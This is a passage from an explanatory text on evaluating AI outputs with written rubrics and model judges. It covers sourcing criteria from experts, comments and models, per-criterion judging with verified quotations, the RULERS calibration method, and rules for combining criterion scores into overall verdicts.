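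She also notices that most of the new summaries have about 95 words, and she is tempted to raise the limit to 100. The right choice depends on where the 80-word limit came from. If 80 words is the most that fits on a phone screen, the summaries are too long and the limit should stay. If she picked 80 because it sounded short, she can change it, but the length the model tends to produce is still a poor guide to the right limit.

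A program can count the words. The EvalGen participants preferred code for counts and formatting, and Shankar and colleagues note that people are bad at judging word counts by eye. The third criterion needs a reader or a model judge to compare each claim with the report. It overlaps with the first, since a summary that names the wrong cause fails both, a defect that is easy to miss in a rubric that looks finished.

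A summary could meet all five criteria and still be hard to follow, for example by opening with the renewal date and mentioning the outage last. The criteria test for the faults she found in her samples, not for everything that makes a summary good.

### Experts, users, comments and models

The operations manager wrote her own criteria. For specialised topics, developers usually have to get them from someone else, and the source affects what the rubric covers.

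For a question about breakfast cereal, a dietitian in Szymanski and colleagues' study set limits of less than 20% of the recommended daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and for protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. GPT-4o's criterion was "a detailed assessment" of the added sugars, which leaves the judge to decide what counts as detailed. The dietitian's limits are the easiest to check, but only someone with her training would know where to set them.

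In both subjects, experts wrote criteria about content and long-term effects, while lay users cared more about layout, plain language and whether they could act on the advice. The models' criteria mostly restated the request. Experts and models sometimes contradicted each other. One teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could try it, but GPT-4o required a breakdown of all the next steps.

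Szymanski and colleagues therefore suggest that experts write criteria before seeing outputs and, if time allows, review the outputs later. Lay users can contribute during ordinary usability testing, and models can draft basic checks from the prompt. This division of work is plausible, but they haven't tried it in practice or tested whether criteria from any of the three sources lead to more reliable scores. The models had only a minimal prompt, and all five are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their generic criteria may be weak evidence of what current models would write.

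With a large budget, OpenAI had 262 physicians write the grading criteria for HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which tests a model's next reply in 5,000 conversations about health. The physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria, or roughly ten for each conversation. Each conversation has its own rubric, so a criterion can specify the particular warning or question that the patient needs, but a new conversation needs a new rubric. ExpertLongBench (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) covers long expert documents and has one rubric for each field. Its criteria are reusable, but they have to be general enough for every document in the field.

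#### Learning criteria from comments

Many organisations already have expert judgement recorded in reviewers' comments on drafts. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for turning such comments into a rubric. A model first reads a set of comments and writes criteria, each with some examples and a description of when it applies. It then uses these criteria to predict what the reviewer wrote about other passages. A judge scores each prediction from 0 to 10 by how well it matches the real comment, and the model revises the rubric where the predictions were wrong. After ten rounds, the researchers kept the version that did best on a separate set of documents and tested it on a third set. In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro preview wrote and revised the rubric, made the predictions and judged them.

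Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft of the rubric and 4.93 with the refined version. Most of the benefit came from having a written rubric, and refining it added little. Just showing the model three similar past comments gave an average of 3.97.

These averages combine tasks with real and artificial comments, and the gains were much larger with the artificial ones. Only two of the tasks used comments from real reviewers. On research proposals, the refined rubric raised the score from 3.00 to 3.42, a gain smaller than the variation between runs without a rubric. On student essays, it raised the score from 7.98 to 8.71. On six other tasks, taken from ExpertLongBench, a model had written the comments from an existing rubric, and the average gain was about 2.7 points. Those comments were based on a tidy set of criteria that could be recovered,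 which real reviewers may never have had.

The refined rubric for research proposals is still useful. It grew from five items to nine, and one of the new items covers literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. But all the comments on proposals came from a single reviewer, so the rubric reflects one person's habits. The method also can't recover a standard that a reviewer never comments on, perhaps because the drafts always meet it. An expert should therefore read the rubric and add any missing standards.

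#### Criteria written by models

Asking a model for criteria takes the least work. In *Learning to Judge* (2026), Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi had five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, write criteria for four sets of texts that people had already scored. The models wrote five to eight criteria per set. For open-ended dialogue, 60% to 100% of a model's distinct criteria matched one that people had used, depending on the model and the prompt. For news summaries, the range was 20% to 80%. These figures don't show how many of the human criteria the models left out, which is the more worrying error.

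Siro and colleagues also had all the models apply criteria written by GPT-4o and by Llama. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. For dialogue, Llama's criteria gave values between 0.73 and 0.81, and GPT-4o's between 0.40 and 0.78. For summaries of biomedical papers, no criterion from either model reached 0.2, and "terminology use" was at zero.

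The same judges also did badly with human-written criteria, so the model-written criteria alone don't explain the result. Their scores for the biomedical summaries correlated with human scores at 0.30 at most, compared with about 0.8 for dialogue. The judges may not have known enough biology to apply anyone's criteria. Newer models should do better, but this result is a reason to test a drafted rubric on the actual material before trusting it. A model's draft can still help someone who doesn't know where to begin. Eight of the nine EvalGen participants were pleasantly surprised by GPT-4's suggestions, though they usually deleted some and added one or two of their own.

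### What experts can't put into words

An older objection to this approach is that experts often recognise good work without being able to list what makes it good. The education researcher D. Royce Sadler made this argument about student work in a 2009 article on preset criteria. A teacher may find that an essay meets every criterion and is still mediocre, or that it fails one and is excellent. She may also notice a quality that matters in this essay but isn't on the list. If so, a longer list won't solve the problem, because the next essay can have another quality that the list omits.

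One EvalGen participant similarly said that people "know a bad output when they see it". The phrase echoes a US Supreme Court justice's famous 1964 comment on obscenity. Shankar and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Paul Gewirtz, who argued that a subjective judgement needn't be irrational, and that a judge may reasonably decide a case as well as she can while still thinking about the standard.

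Some knowledge that seems tacit simply hasn't been stated. Two EvalGen participants both had a criterion against hashtags. One didn't want the model to extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while the other accepted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check for the symbol, which matched only the second participant's grades. Neither rule is hard to write down once somebody notices the difference. Sadler's objection concerns what remains after all such differences are written down, and how much remains depends on the task. For the incident summary, it may be a matter of flow and emphasis, while a letter of condolence might depend on it almost entirely.

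The low scores for predicting comments on research proposals fit the objection, since even with a refined rubric the predictions matched little of what the reviewer wrote. But reviewers also choose somewhat arbitrarily what to comment on, and even a complete rubric can't predict those choices.

A rubric can also include worked examples, which let the judge see a standard that the rubric's author can't fully describe. Siro and colleagues tested this by giving judges the human criteria with and without sample outputs and their scores. Across five models and four sets of texts, the examples brought the judge's scores closer to the human ones in 13 of 20 cases and moved them slightly further away in six. The largest gain was for GPT-4o on biomedical summaries, where the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.30. So examples help a little, though a judge may score outputs on surface features they share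 with the examples, such as length, instead of the quality the examples illustrate.

The rubric can also include an "other" criterion, under which the grader reports any important merit or fault that the list doesn't cover and quotes the passage. A remark that keeps coming up should become its own criterion in the next version. Graders could end up using "other" as a holistic score. To prevent this, an entry there can send the output to a person instead of changing the score directly.

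Referring an output to a person is also best when nobody has managed to describe the quality being judged. Szymanski and colleagues found that some participants left criteria broad on purpose, to mark places where people needed to discuss the case. Forcing such a criterion into a yes-or-no question would hide the disagreement without settling it. But referral takes expert time, and if half the outputs need it, the model judge saves much less time than it seemed to.

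Sadler's objection is strongest against the claim that an output must be good if it passes every criterion. It is much weaker against treating a failed criterion as evidence of a fault. If the summary says that 2,140 customers couldn't pay and the report says 1,240, the summary is wrong, even if an expert thinks it reads well.

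## Applying each criterion and tying it to evidence

A judge with a written rubric can still skip a criterion, or fail an output without showing where the fault lies. To prevent this, a program can split the output into numbered units, usually sentences, and prompt the judge to assess one criterion at a time. The judge must either return a decision with a supporting quotation and its unit number, or report that it can't assess the criterion. The program then checks that the quotation appears in that unit.

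Take the invented incident report, in which an expired certificate kept 1,240 customers from paying. A model's summary of it has three sentences:

> (1) An expired security certificate stopped card payments on 3 March. (2) The outage lasted 47 minutes and affected 2,140 customers. (3) Engineers have installed a new certificate.

For three of the criteria, the judge's record might look like this:

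| Criterion | Decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| States the cause as specifically as the report does | Met | Sentence 1: "An expired security certificate" |
| Every claim appears in the report or follows from its figures | Not met | Sentence 2: "2,140 customers"; report: "1,240 customers could not pay" |
| Names the next action | Not met | None |

The program can confirm that both quotations in the second row exist, and a manager can see the conflict without rereading either text. The third row gives the program nothing to look for, because the summary never mentions the automatic renewal.

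### One criterion per call

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin et al., 2026) measures how accurately judges decide single criteria. Each test item contains an instruction, a real model's response and one criterion, and the judge decides whether the response meets the criterion. To find difficult items, the researchers had four judge models judge all the criteria in each checklist in one pass, then dropped every criterion on which all four agreed. The four models then judged the remaining criteria one by one, and the 2,034 items with a unanimous verdict became the easy set. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the rest, and the 1,452 on which they agreed became the hard set.

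GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard one. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on met and on unmet criteria, so guessing gives 50%. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%. o3, which had helped set the labels, scored highest at 84.8%. People agreed with the labels on 85% of 160 sampled items, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes are probably mistakes in the labels. Judges should do better on an ordinary rubric, which includes the easy criteria the researchers dropped.

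On a mix of both sets, GPT-4.1 was 82.2% accurate when it judged each criterion in a separate call and gave its reasons first, and 70.4% accurate when it judged the whole checklist at once, also with reasons. For Qwen2.5 32B, the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%. But the test favours separate calls. It includes only items on which judges had disagreed when they saw the whole checklist, and the easy set's labels come from separate calls. So the gain on an ordinary rubric is probably smaller than GPT-4.1's 12 points.

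Pan and colleagues also had GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B and GPT-5.1 score the same set of responses, a comparison that doesn't depend on the labels. The three judges' scores ranged from 55% to 80% when they received the whole checklist in one call and gave no reasons, but only from 62% to 74% with separate calls and reasons. The choice of judge therefore mattered less in the second setup, although a 12-point gap could still reorder a leaderboard.

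Most judges did comparatively badly on criteria about format, persona, topic and general quality. GPT-4o judged only 61.3% of the ordering criteria correctly, which is another reason to use a program for any criterion that a program can check.

Grading each criterion in a separate call requires many calls. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe an open-source grading tool that makes N × M calls per output for N judges and M criteria. They used it to grade three AI research tools on 65 questions, with 931 criteria in all. Two judges made 5,586 decisions, which cost 130 dollars (about 112 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 18 for Gemini 3 Flash). The two agreed on 78.5% of the decisions, with a kappa of 0.53. In three-quarters of the disagreements, Gemini marked a criterion as met and Claude marked it as unmet, but without an independent check we can't tell which judge was right.

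When a criterion has several answer options instead of a yes or no, Autorubric shuffles them and gives each a fixed value, so that an option's place in the list doesn't determine its score. The benefit of shuffling seems to depend on the judge. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on 80 chatbot conversations, with one run per set-up, turning off the shuffling lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.3 for GPT-5.4 nano, but raised it by 4.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's agreement with the reference labels was close to chance either way, so its gain may well be noise.

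Judging each criterion separately can also hide information the judge needs. In a test on students' chemistry answers, Gemini 3 Flash matched the human graders on 81% of decisions overall, but on one criterion it matched them for only 5 of 32 students. That criterion was for *partially* explaining how potential energy relates to ionisation energy, and the judge gave credit for it more freely than the graders did. Another criterion, worth twice as much, covered the full explanation, and the graders probably treated the two as alternatives. A judge that is given only the partial criterion lacks this information, and a full explanation also meets that criterion if it is read literally.

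Chen and colleagues include independence in their definition of a rubric, meaning that a grader can decide each criterion without the others. When two criteria depend on each other, the rubric's author needs to state the connection in the text, for example "explains the relationship partially but not fully".

### When the judge can't tell

A judge that can only answer "met" or "not met" has to guess when the material it needs is missing. Autorubric therefore allows a third verdict, "cannot assess", for cases such as garbled text or a missing attachment. In its prompt, Autorubric instructs the judge to use this verdict rarely, and not when the criterion isn't met. For example, if an incident summary leaves out the next action, the right verdict is "not met". If the report being summarized failed to load, the right verdict on whether the summary added any claims is "cannot assess".

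The user also has to decide how an abstention affects the score. Suppose an output meets two of four equally weighted criteria and fails a third, and the judge can't assess the fourth. Leaving out the fourth gives a score of 2/3, or 0.67. Counting it as zero gives 0.5, and half credit gives 0.625. Autorubric leaves out unassessed criteria by default. That is fair when an attachment went missing by accident, but it could favor an output that is hard to check. The number of abstentions should therefore appear next to the score.

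### RULERS: locking, quoting and calibrating

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RULERS, a fuller procedure for tasks that already have a written rubric and some human scores, such as marking school essays. It has three stages.

In the first stage, a language model turns the rubric into a bundle with five parts:

- traits, which are broad qualities such as organisation
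- a checklist, in which every item belongs to one trait
- score anchors, which describe what high, middling and low scores look like
- evidence rules
- a hash, which is a short code computed from the bundle's contents, so that any later edit would change it

RULERS then uses the same bundle for every output. This locking matters because the model writes a different bundle each time it compiles the same rubric. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o compile each of four rubrics three times, producing 20 checklist items each time. Only one of the 240 items had no basis in the original rubric. But for the summarisation rubric, the number of items that required a quotation from a single sentence averaged 11.7 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Two developers who each compiled that rubric could therefore require quite different evidence.

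In the second stage, the judge receives the bundle and the output, split into numbered sentences and paragraphs. It rates each checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). Unlike Autorubric, RULERS has the judge rate all 20 items in a single call. A program then averages the decisions for each trait and converts the average to the trait's scale:

$$\mu_k = \frac{\text{sum of the decisions for trait } k}{2 \times \text{number of items for trait } k}$$

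$$s_k = \text{round}\big(L + \mu_k (U - L)\big)$$

Here $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest scores on the scale. If a trait has five items and the decisions are 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, then $\mu_k$ is 6/10. On a scale from 1 to 6, the trait score is 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.

The evidence that the judge has to provide depends on the type of item:

| Type of item | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Local | States a clear position | A quotation from one sentence |
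| Passage | Explains how the evidence supports the position | A passage from one paragraph |
| Whole text | Keeps an overall focused flow | A short diagnosis with supporting passages |
| Weakly groundable | Is readable enough for the task | Lower confidence, or a flag for human review |

For the first three types, a program checks that each quotation appears in the sentence or paragraph the judge cited. This catches invented quotations and wrong references. However, the prompt requires a fixed number of quotations per trait, not one per item. In Hong and colleagues' worked example, the judge graded an essay in favour of joining the Seagoing Cowboys programme and returned eight pieces of evidence for 20 decisions. All eight passed the check, but they can't document every decision.

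The third stage is calibration. A judge may apply the checklist well and still be stricter or more lenient than human markers, so RULERS fits its results to human scores on 200 labelled examples. The inputs are the trait scores, the length of the text, the judge's confidence and uncertainty, and an indicator for ties. A ridge regression, which keeps its weights small to avoid overfitting, combines these inputs, their squares and their products into one number, $z$. RULERS then converts $z$ to a final score by rank:

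$$\hat{y} = \text{round}\big(F_Y^{-1}(F_Z(z))\big)$$

$F_Z(z)$ is the share of labelled examples with the same or a lower $z$, and $F_Y^{-1}$ gives the human score at that rank. An essay that ranks above 70% of the examples gets the 70th-percentile human score.

Text length affects the final score even though it isn't one of the traits. Two essays with identical checklist decisions can get different final scores because one is longer, and a reader couldn't explain the difference from the checklist or the quotations.

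### What each part of RULERS adds

Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on four datasets with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models, all far behind the best judges of late 2026. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa. With GPT-4o, it was higher than for direct scoring from the rubric on every dataset:

- from 0.44 to 0.71 on ASAP 2.0, a set of school essays
- from 0.28 to 0.54 on DREsS, essays by learners of English
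- from 0.17 to 0.42 on SummHF, a set of summaries
- from 0.50 to 0.63 on WebNLG, short texts generated from structured data

On SummHF, the Llama judges did better with CheckEval, an older checklist method that doesn't verify quotations, than with RULERS. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.26 with CheckEval and 0.21 with RULERS. The 70-billion-parameter model did almost equally well with both, reaching 0.46 and 0.45.

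These comparisons gave RULERS 200 human scores to learn from and the other methods none. The researchers therefore ran a control with GPT-4o mini, in which the other methods got the same calibration step:

| Dataset | Direct scoring | Direct scoring, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| DREsS | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| SummHF | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| WebNLG | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

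Calibrating the direct scores closed about a third of the gap to RULERS on the two essay datasets and over half on the other two. With only 100 labelled examples, calibrated direct scoring beat RULERS on SummHF, 0.37 to 0.34.

Even this control isn't quite fair, because the calibration step received trait scores, length and confidence for RULERS but only a final score for the other methods. Longer essays often get higher marks, so some of RULERS' large remaining lead on essays may come from length. Including length in the calibration of the other methods would test this.

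The researchers also removed one part of RULERS at a time, again with GPT-4o mini. Without the evidence requirement, weighted kappa fell by 0.02 to 0.05, depending on the dataset. It fell by 0.02 to 0.07 when the judge had to reinterpret the raw rubric for each output, and by 0.04 to 0.11 without the conversion by rank. Several of these drops are within the margin of error. The version without the conversion still used the regression on human scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well the checklist and quotations work without human scores.

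The quotations thus improved agreement only slightly. The better reason to require them is that people can check them, though they also make grading more expensive. RULERS used about 4,800 tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for) per ASAP essay, over three times as many as direct scoring.

### Judges and lawyers on the same issues

An overall human score can't show whether a judge decided each criterion correctly. Lee, On and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, where lawyers and model judges answered the same narrow questions. Their dataset, LEGIT, has about 24,000 Korean civil and administrative cases. For each one, a language model broke the court's judgment into a tree of issues. In one case, an insurer had to pay only if a death was an accident that was sudden, fortuitous and external, and each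 of these conditions became a separate issue.

An AI system reads the facts of a case and predicts the ruling, with its reasoning. The AI judge then takes the issues one at a time and decides whether the reasoning covers each issue and, if so, whether it reaches the court's conclusion.

Two groups of licensed Korean lawyers did the same for 44 cases. Lee and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between the two groups of lawyers was 0.87, so the questions were clear enough for experts to answer similarly. Agreement with the lawyers was 0.62 to 0.74 for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other judges from those two families, but only 0.20 for the small open model Gemma 3 4B. These figures compare total scores, so an undeserved point on one issue can offset a missed point on another.

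Most of the judges' errors were too lenient. Gemini 2.0 Flash often gave credit for issues the lawyers considered missing and conclusions they considered wrong, but it rarely withheld credit the lawyers would have given. Lee and colleagues think judges accept legal concepts that are merely similar to the right one. In the insurance case, for example, a lenient judge might accept a remark that the death was unexpected as addressing whether its cause was external. Smaller models from the same family tended to be stricter and therefore agreed better with the lawyers, so the strongest model is not necessarily the best judge.

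The researchers also had the judges give each response a single score from 0 to 10, with the full court judgment in the prompt. The judges agreed with one another more when they graded issue by issue. This is evidence that narrow questions are more reliable, but judges that are lenient in the same way will also agree.

### Genuine quotations and missing passages

A judge that confuses two legal concepts can still quote the response word for word, and the program confirms only that the quoted words appear there. One checklist item for the Seagoing Cowboys essay was whether the writer "orders reasons in a coherent progression". The judge rated it partly present and cited a sentence in which the student promises "a few different reasons". The quotation is genuine, but it comes before the reasons, so it can't show whether their order makes sense.

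A quotation can also match the text exactly but change its meaning by leaving out a word. For example, "customers lost card details" is an exact match for part of a summary that states "no customers lost card details". Since the units are numbered, the program can avoid this by displaying the whole sentence around each quotation. An accurate quotation can also fail to match because of a harmless difference, such as a curly apostrophe or a line break, so the program should standardise these before it compares the texts.

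A person still has to read the passage alongside the criterion and check whether it supports the judge's decision. A second model judge could do a first pass, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. For example, if both treat "unexpected" and "external" as synonyms, the second will approve the first one's error.

Omissions are harder to document because no quotation from the summary can prove that something is missing. The judge can quote the incident report's line about automatic renewal to show that there was a next action to mention, but a reader has to go through the whole output to confirm that it was left out. This takes seconds for a three-sentence summary, but for a forty-page output it is most of the work the judge was meant to save.

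The judge can make this easier by returning the closest passage it found and explaining why it falls short. For the incident summary, that would be sentence 3, which covers the repair but no future step. The reader can catch a mistake if the explanation is wrong, but even if it is right, the judge may have missed a better passage. On a long output, a program can search for likely words, such as "renewal" or the date, or ask the judge about each part separately.

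For some criteria, one quotation can't justify a pass either. A summary meets the criterion "adds no claim absent from the report" only if the report supports every claim, so the judge has to check each claim and cite the line that supports it. In the example, sentence 2 needs two entries, because the report supports the 47 minutes but not the 2,140 customers.

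## From criterion scores to an overall verdict

Once a judge has decided each criterion, a person or a program has to turn those decisions into a verdict. This is easy if one output does at least as well as the other on every criterion. If each output wins on some criteria, the list of criteria doesn't determine which one is better overall.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, a different team from the one behind RubricEval, illustrate this with the question "How can I get to campus?" Response A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Response B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria, and the last two columns give two ways to weight them:

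| Criterion | A | B | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Total for A / total for B** | | | **0.70 / 0.30** | **0.30 / 0.70** |

Two people can agree on every score in this table and still disagree about the winner. The first weighting might suit a visitor who wants to know the options, and the second a visitor who is already late. The rubric therefore needs a trade-off rule, which states how to reach a verdict when criteria conflict. Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when a judge names a winner without declaring the trade-off that the verdict depends on. The term describes the verdict, not the judge's intentions.

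### Verdicts that hold under every permitted weighting

A rubric's author may not know the exact weights but may still be able to rule some out. Pan and colleagues therefore work with a set of permitted weightings, $W$. Let $x_k$ be A's score minus B's score on criterion $k$, and let the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The gap between the two totals is $\sum_k w_k x_k$, and over all the permitted weightings it lies in this interval:

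$$\left[\min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k,\ \ \max_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k\right]$$

If the whole interval is above zero, A wins under every permitted weighting, and the rubric supports a verdict for A. If it is all below zero, the rubric supports B, and otherwise it supports neither. In the travel example, the gap runs from −0.40 to 0.40 if the author permits the two weightings in the table and all weightings between them.

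The author can then narrow the range of weights. If she decides that the first two criteria must carry at least 60% of the weight, A leads by at least 0.20 and wins. Narrowing the range can settle undecided cases, but it never reverses a verdict that the wider range already supported.

Many rubrics give no weights. For these, under the strict Pareto rule, one output beats another only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Such an output would win under any set of positive weights. If the two outputs are equal on every criterion, the result is a tie. If each is better on some criterion, the result is "undetermined".

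### The weighted sum

Most rubric graders avoid undetermined results by adding up the scores. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the usual formula for pass-or-fail criteria:

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k v_k$$

Here $v_k$ is 1 if the output meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and each weight represents that criterion's importance. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), graders typically give all $K$ criteria the same weight, $1/K$. The verdict then depends on how the rubric's author divided up the standard. If she splits accuracy into four criteria and leaves clarity as one, accuracy counts four times as much as clarity, even though the criteria are weighted equally.

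The paper's own objection to equal weights is that they count an unreliable decision as much as a reliable one, and judges assess some criteria, such as tone, less reliably than others, such as length. But giving more weight to the reliable criteria would increase the influence of a word limit and reduce that of tone, even where tone matters more to the reader.

Weights can also be negative, so that meeting a criterion lowers the score. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) grades research answers with 3,934 criteria, of which 415 have negative weights. A program divides the total points from all the criteria by the most an answer could earn from the positive ones. In a sum like this, enough small merits can offset a serious fault.

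*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the total when a judge gives each one a continuous score. Suppose a judge's score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when an output meets one criterion, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it meets another. The judge correctly distinguishes met from unmet in both cases, yet meeting the first criterion adds four times as much to the total. Pass-or-fail scores avoid this because meeting any criterion raises its score from 0 to 1.

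Some evidence suggests that the choice of weights makes little difference on average. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's decisions fixed and varied only how they were combined. No method was consistently more accurate. One reweighting scheme raised accuracy by 0.27 percentage points with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, but the plain weighted sum did best with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The paper concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. These results fit the travel example. Changing positive weights can only change the winner where the criteria conflict, so we can learn little about those contested pairs from an average over many pairs.

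### Judges that name a winner anyway

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether judges withhold a verdict when criteria conflict. The tasks are simple, such as comparing two numbers or converting units, and a program can check all five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, length and the use of a required word. In one pair, both responses correctly answer that 66 is larger than 11. Only A includes the two required supporting facts, but it exceeds the word limit, which B meets.

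In the main test, the judges received the strict Pareto rule and a list showing whether A, B or neither had won each criterion, but not the responses themselves. The prompt forbade weights, priorities and majority voting, and required the answer "underdetermined" for every conflict. Six open-weight models, all without reasoning, made no mistakes on the 2,855 pairs without a conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, the share for which they named a winner ranged from 9% (Mistral Small 24B) to 81% (GLM-4 9B).

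Part of this was position bias. When the researchers swapped the labels, GLM-4 9B picked whichever response was labelled A both times on 766 pairs. But in 577 cases across five of the models, the judge chose the same response in both orders, and it was always the one that had won more criteria. In these cases, the judges behaved as if they were counting how many criteria each response had won, which the prompt had banned.

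Turning on reasoning nearly eliminated the violations. Qwen3 8B, EXAONE 4.0 32B and Qwen3.8 27B judged every possible combination of results on five criteria, in both orders and three formats. They named a winner in 2,075 of 9,720 conflict judgments with reasoning off and in 2 with reasoning on. These models can follow a trade-off rule when the prompt states one and the scores are exact.

An ordinary prompt doesn't state a rule for reaching an overall verdict, so a judge that names a winner in a conflict isn't breaking one. When the six original judges read the responses and were asked only to choose the better one overall, with ties allowed, they named a winner in 97% to 100% of a subset of 849 conflicts.

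GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest judge in the study, then judged 200 conflicting pairs of responses in both orders, 400 cases in all. With the Pareto rule in the prompt, it answered "underdetermined" every time. A second version of the prompt had no trade-off rule and asked it to compare the responses on each criterion and give an overall verdict. It was allowed to explain its choice and could still answer "underdetermined", but it named a winner in 176 cases. In 119 of those (29.8% of the 400), it stated no premise for the trade-off, and 52 of the 119 answers contained no explanation.

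The verdicts here also followed the majority of criteria. GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 23 of the 24 cases where one response won four criteria and the other won one, but in only 8 of the 148 cases where each won a single criterion. Following the majority is a defensible default, but it gives a missing keyword the same weight as a wrong answer.

The 29.8% comes from artificial tasks, and the judge disclosed more when comparing real chatbot responses. On pairs from MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, it named a winner in 36 of the 37 cases where it reported a conflict, and stated a premise in 29 of them.

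### Agreement with the person whose verdict counts

A verdict can follow its rule exactly and still contradict the preference of the person it is meant to serve. Pan and colleagues tested for this on MultiPref without any model judge. Four people compared each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and each also gave an overall preference. The researchers applied the Pareto rule to one person's criterion scores and compared the result with that person's overall preference. The two were opposite in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%).

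They then replaced the person's criterion scores with the average of the other three people's. The rule and the overall preference stayed the same, but the disagreements rose to 780, or 28.8%. Substituting a single other person's scores gave a similar rate on a slightly smaller set, so averaging wasn't the cause.

The 0.6% probably makes the rule look better than it is, because someone who gives three criterion scores and an overall preference for the same pair is likely to keep them consistent. The 28.8% includes simple disagreement about which response is better. Even so, the gap between the two figures is large, and no trade-off rule can correct criterion scores that the intended reader wouldn't have given.

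Model judges have the same difficulty. For 23 pairs, all four people agreed on which response won each criterion, and different criteria favored different responses. GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid cases, even with the Pareto rule in its prompt. In those 16 cases, it applied the rule correctly, but its own criterion scores did not conflict. Qwen3.8 27B did the same in 35 of 46 cases.

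HUMAINE, a larger set of human comparisons, gives an idea of how many more errors result from settling more conflicts. People compared two responses on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and safety, and also named an overall winner. Pan and colleagues applied several rules to the criterion scores in 30,425 comparisons. The error rates below exclude comparisons that the person called a tie overall.

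| Rule | Comparisons decided | Decisions against the person's overall choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Pareto | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Every weight between 0.20 and 0.40 | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| Equal weights | 87.8% | 1.9% |

Under the second rule, a response that wins three criteria and loses one always wins overall, since its total is at least 0.60 to 0.40. A response that wins two, loses one and ties on the fourth may only tie overall, at 0.40 each, so the rule leaves that case open. The 756 decisions this rule added to the Pareto ones were wrong 3.9% of the time. Equal weights also settle the two-against-one cases, with an error rate of about 13%, calculated by subtracting the published counts. Each added set of decisions is therefore less accurate, but equal weights still match the person's choice 98% of the time overall, which would be good enough for many uses.

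The researchers also tried a version that let safety carry up to 55% of the weight. This version gave no verdict when one response won the other three criteria but lost on safety. By subtraction, the person's overall choice went against the majority of criteria in about 6% of these 238 cases, compared with 3% of the other three-against-one cases. So these raters seldom let safety alone decide their overall choice. Knowing this helps a developer predict what users will prefer, but agreement with these raters is the wrong test of a rule meant to keep unsafe answers out.

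People who can't put numbers on their priorities can instead decide a few example conflicts between criteria, and a program can work out which weightings fit their choices. On MultiPref, up to four examples per person were enough to decide another 110 comparisons, but the verdict was wrong for 16 of the 106 that had a clear overall preference. For 2 of the 80 people, no fixed weighting fitted their choices on the examples.

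### Overall verdicts that don't follow from the scores

Many prompts have the judge score the criteria and then give its own overall verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested how closely the two are related. They used the 500 user queries of the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark. The judge compared each response with one from a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. It used a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", then gave an overall verdict on the same scale. The researchers fitted a regression to these results:

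$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict in comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the criterion's weight, chosen to best reproduce the judge's verdicts. $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict that the criterion scores don't explain. A second version added squares and products of the scores, in case a criterion mattered more when another one was low. Feuer and colleagues define "schematic adherence" as the share of variance in the verdicts that the better-fitting version explains.

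| Judge | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ 32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ 32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

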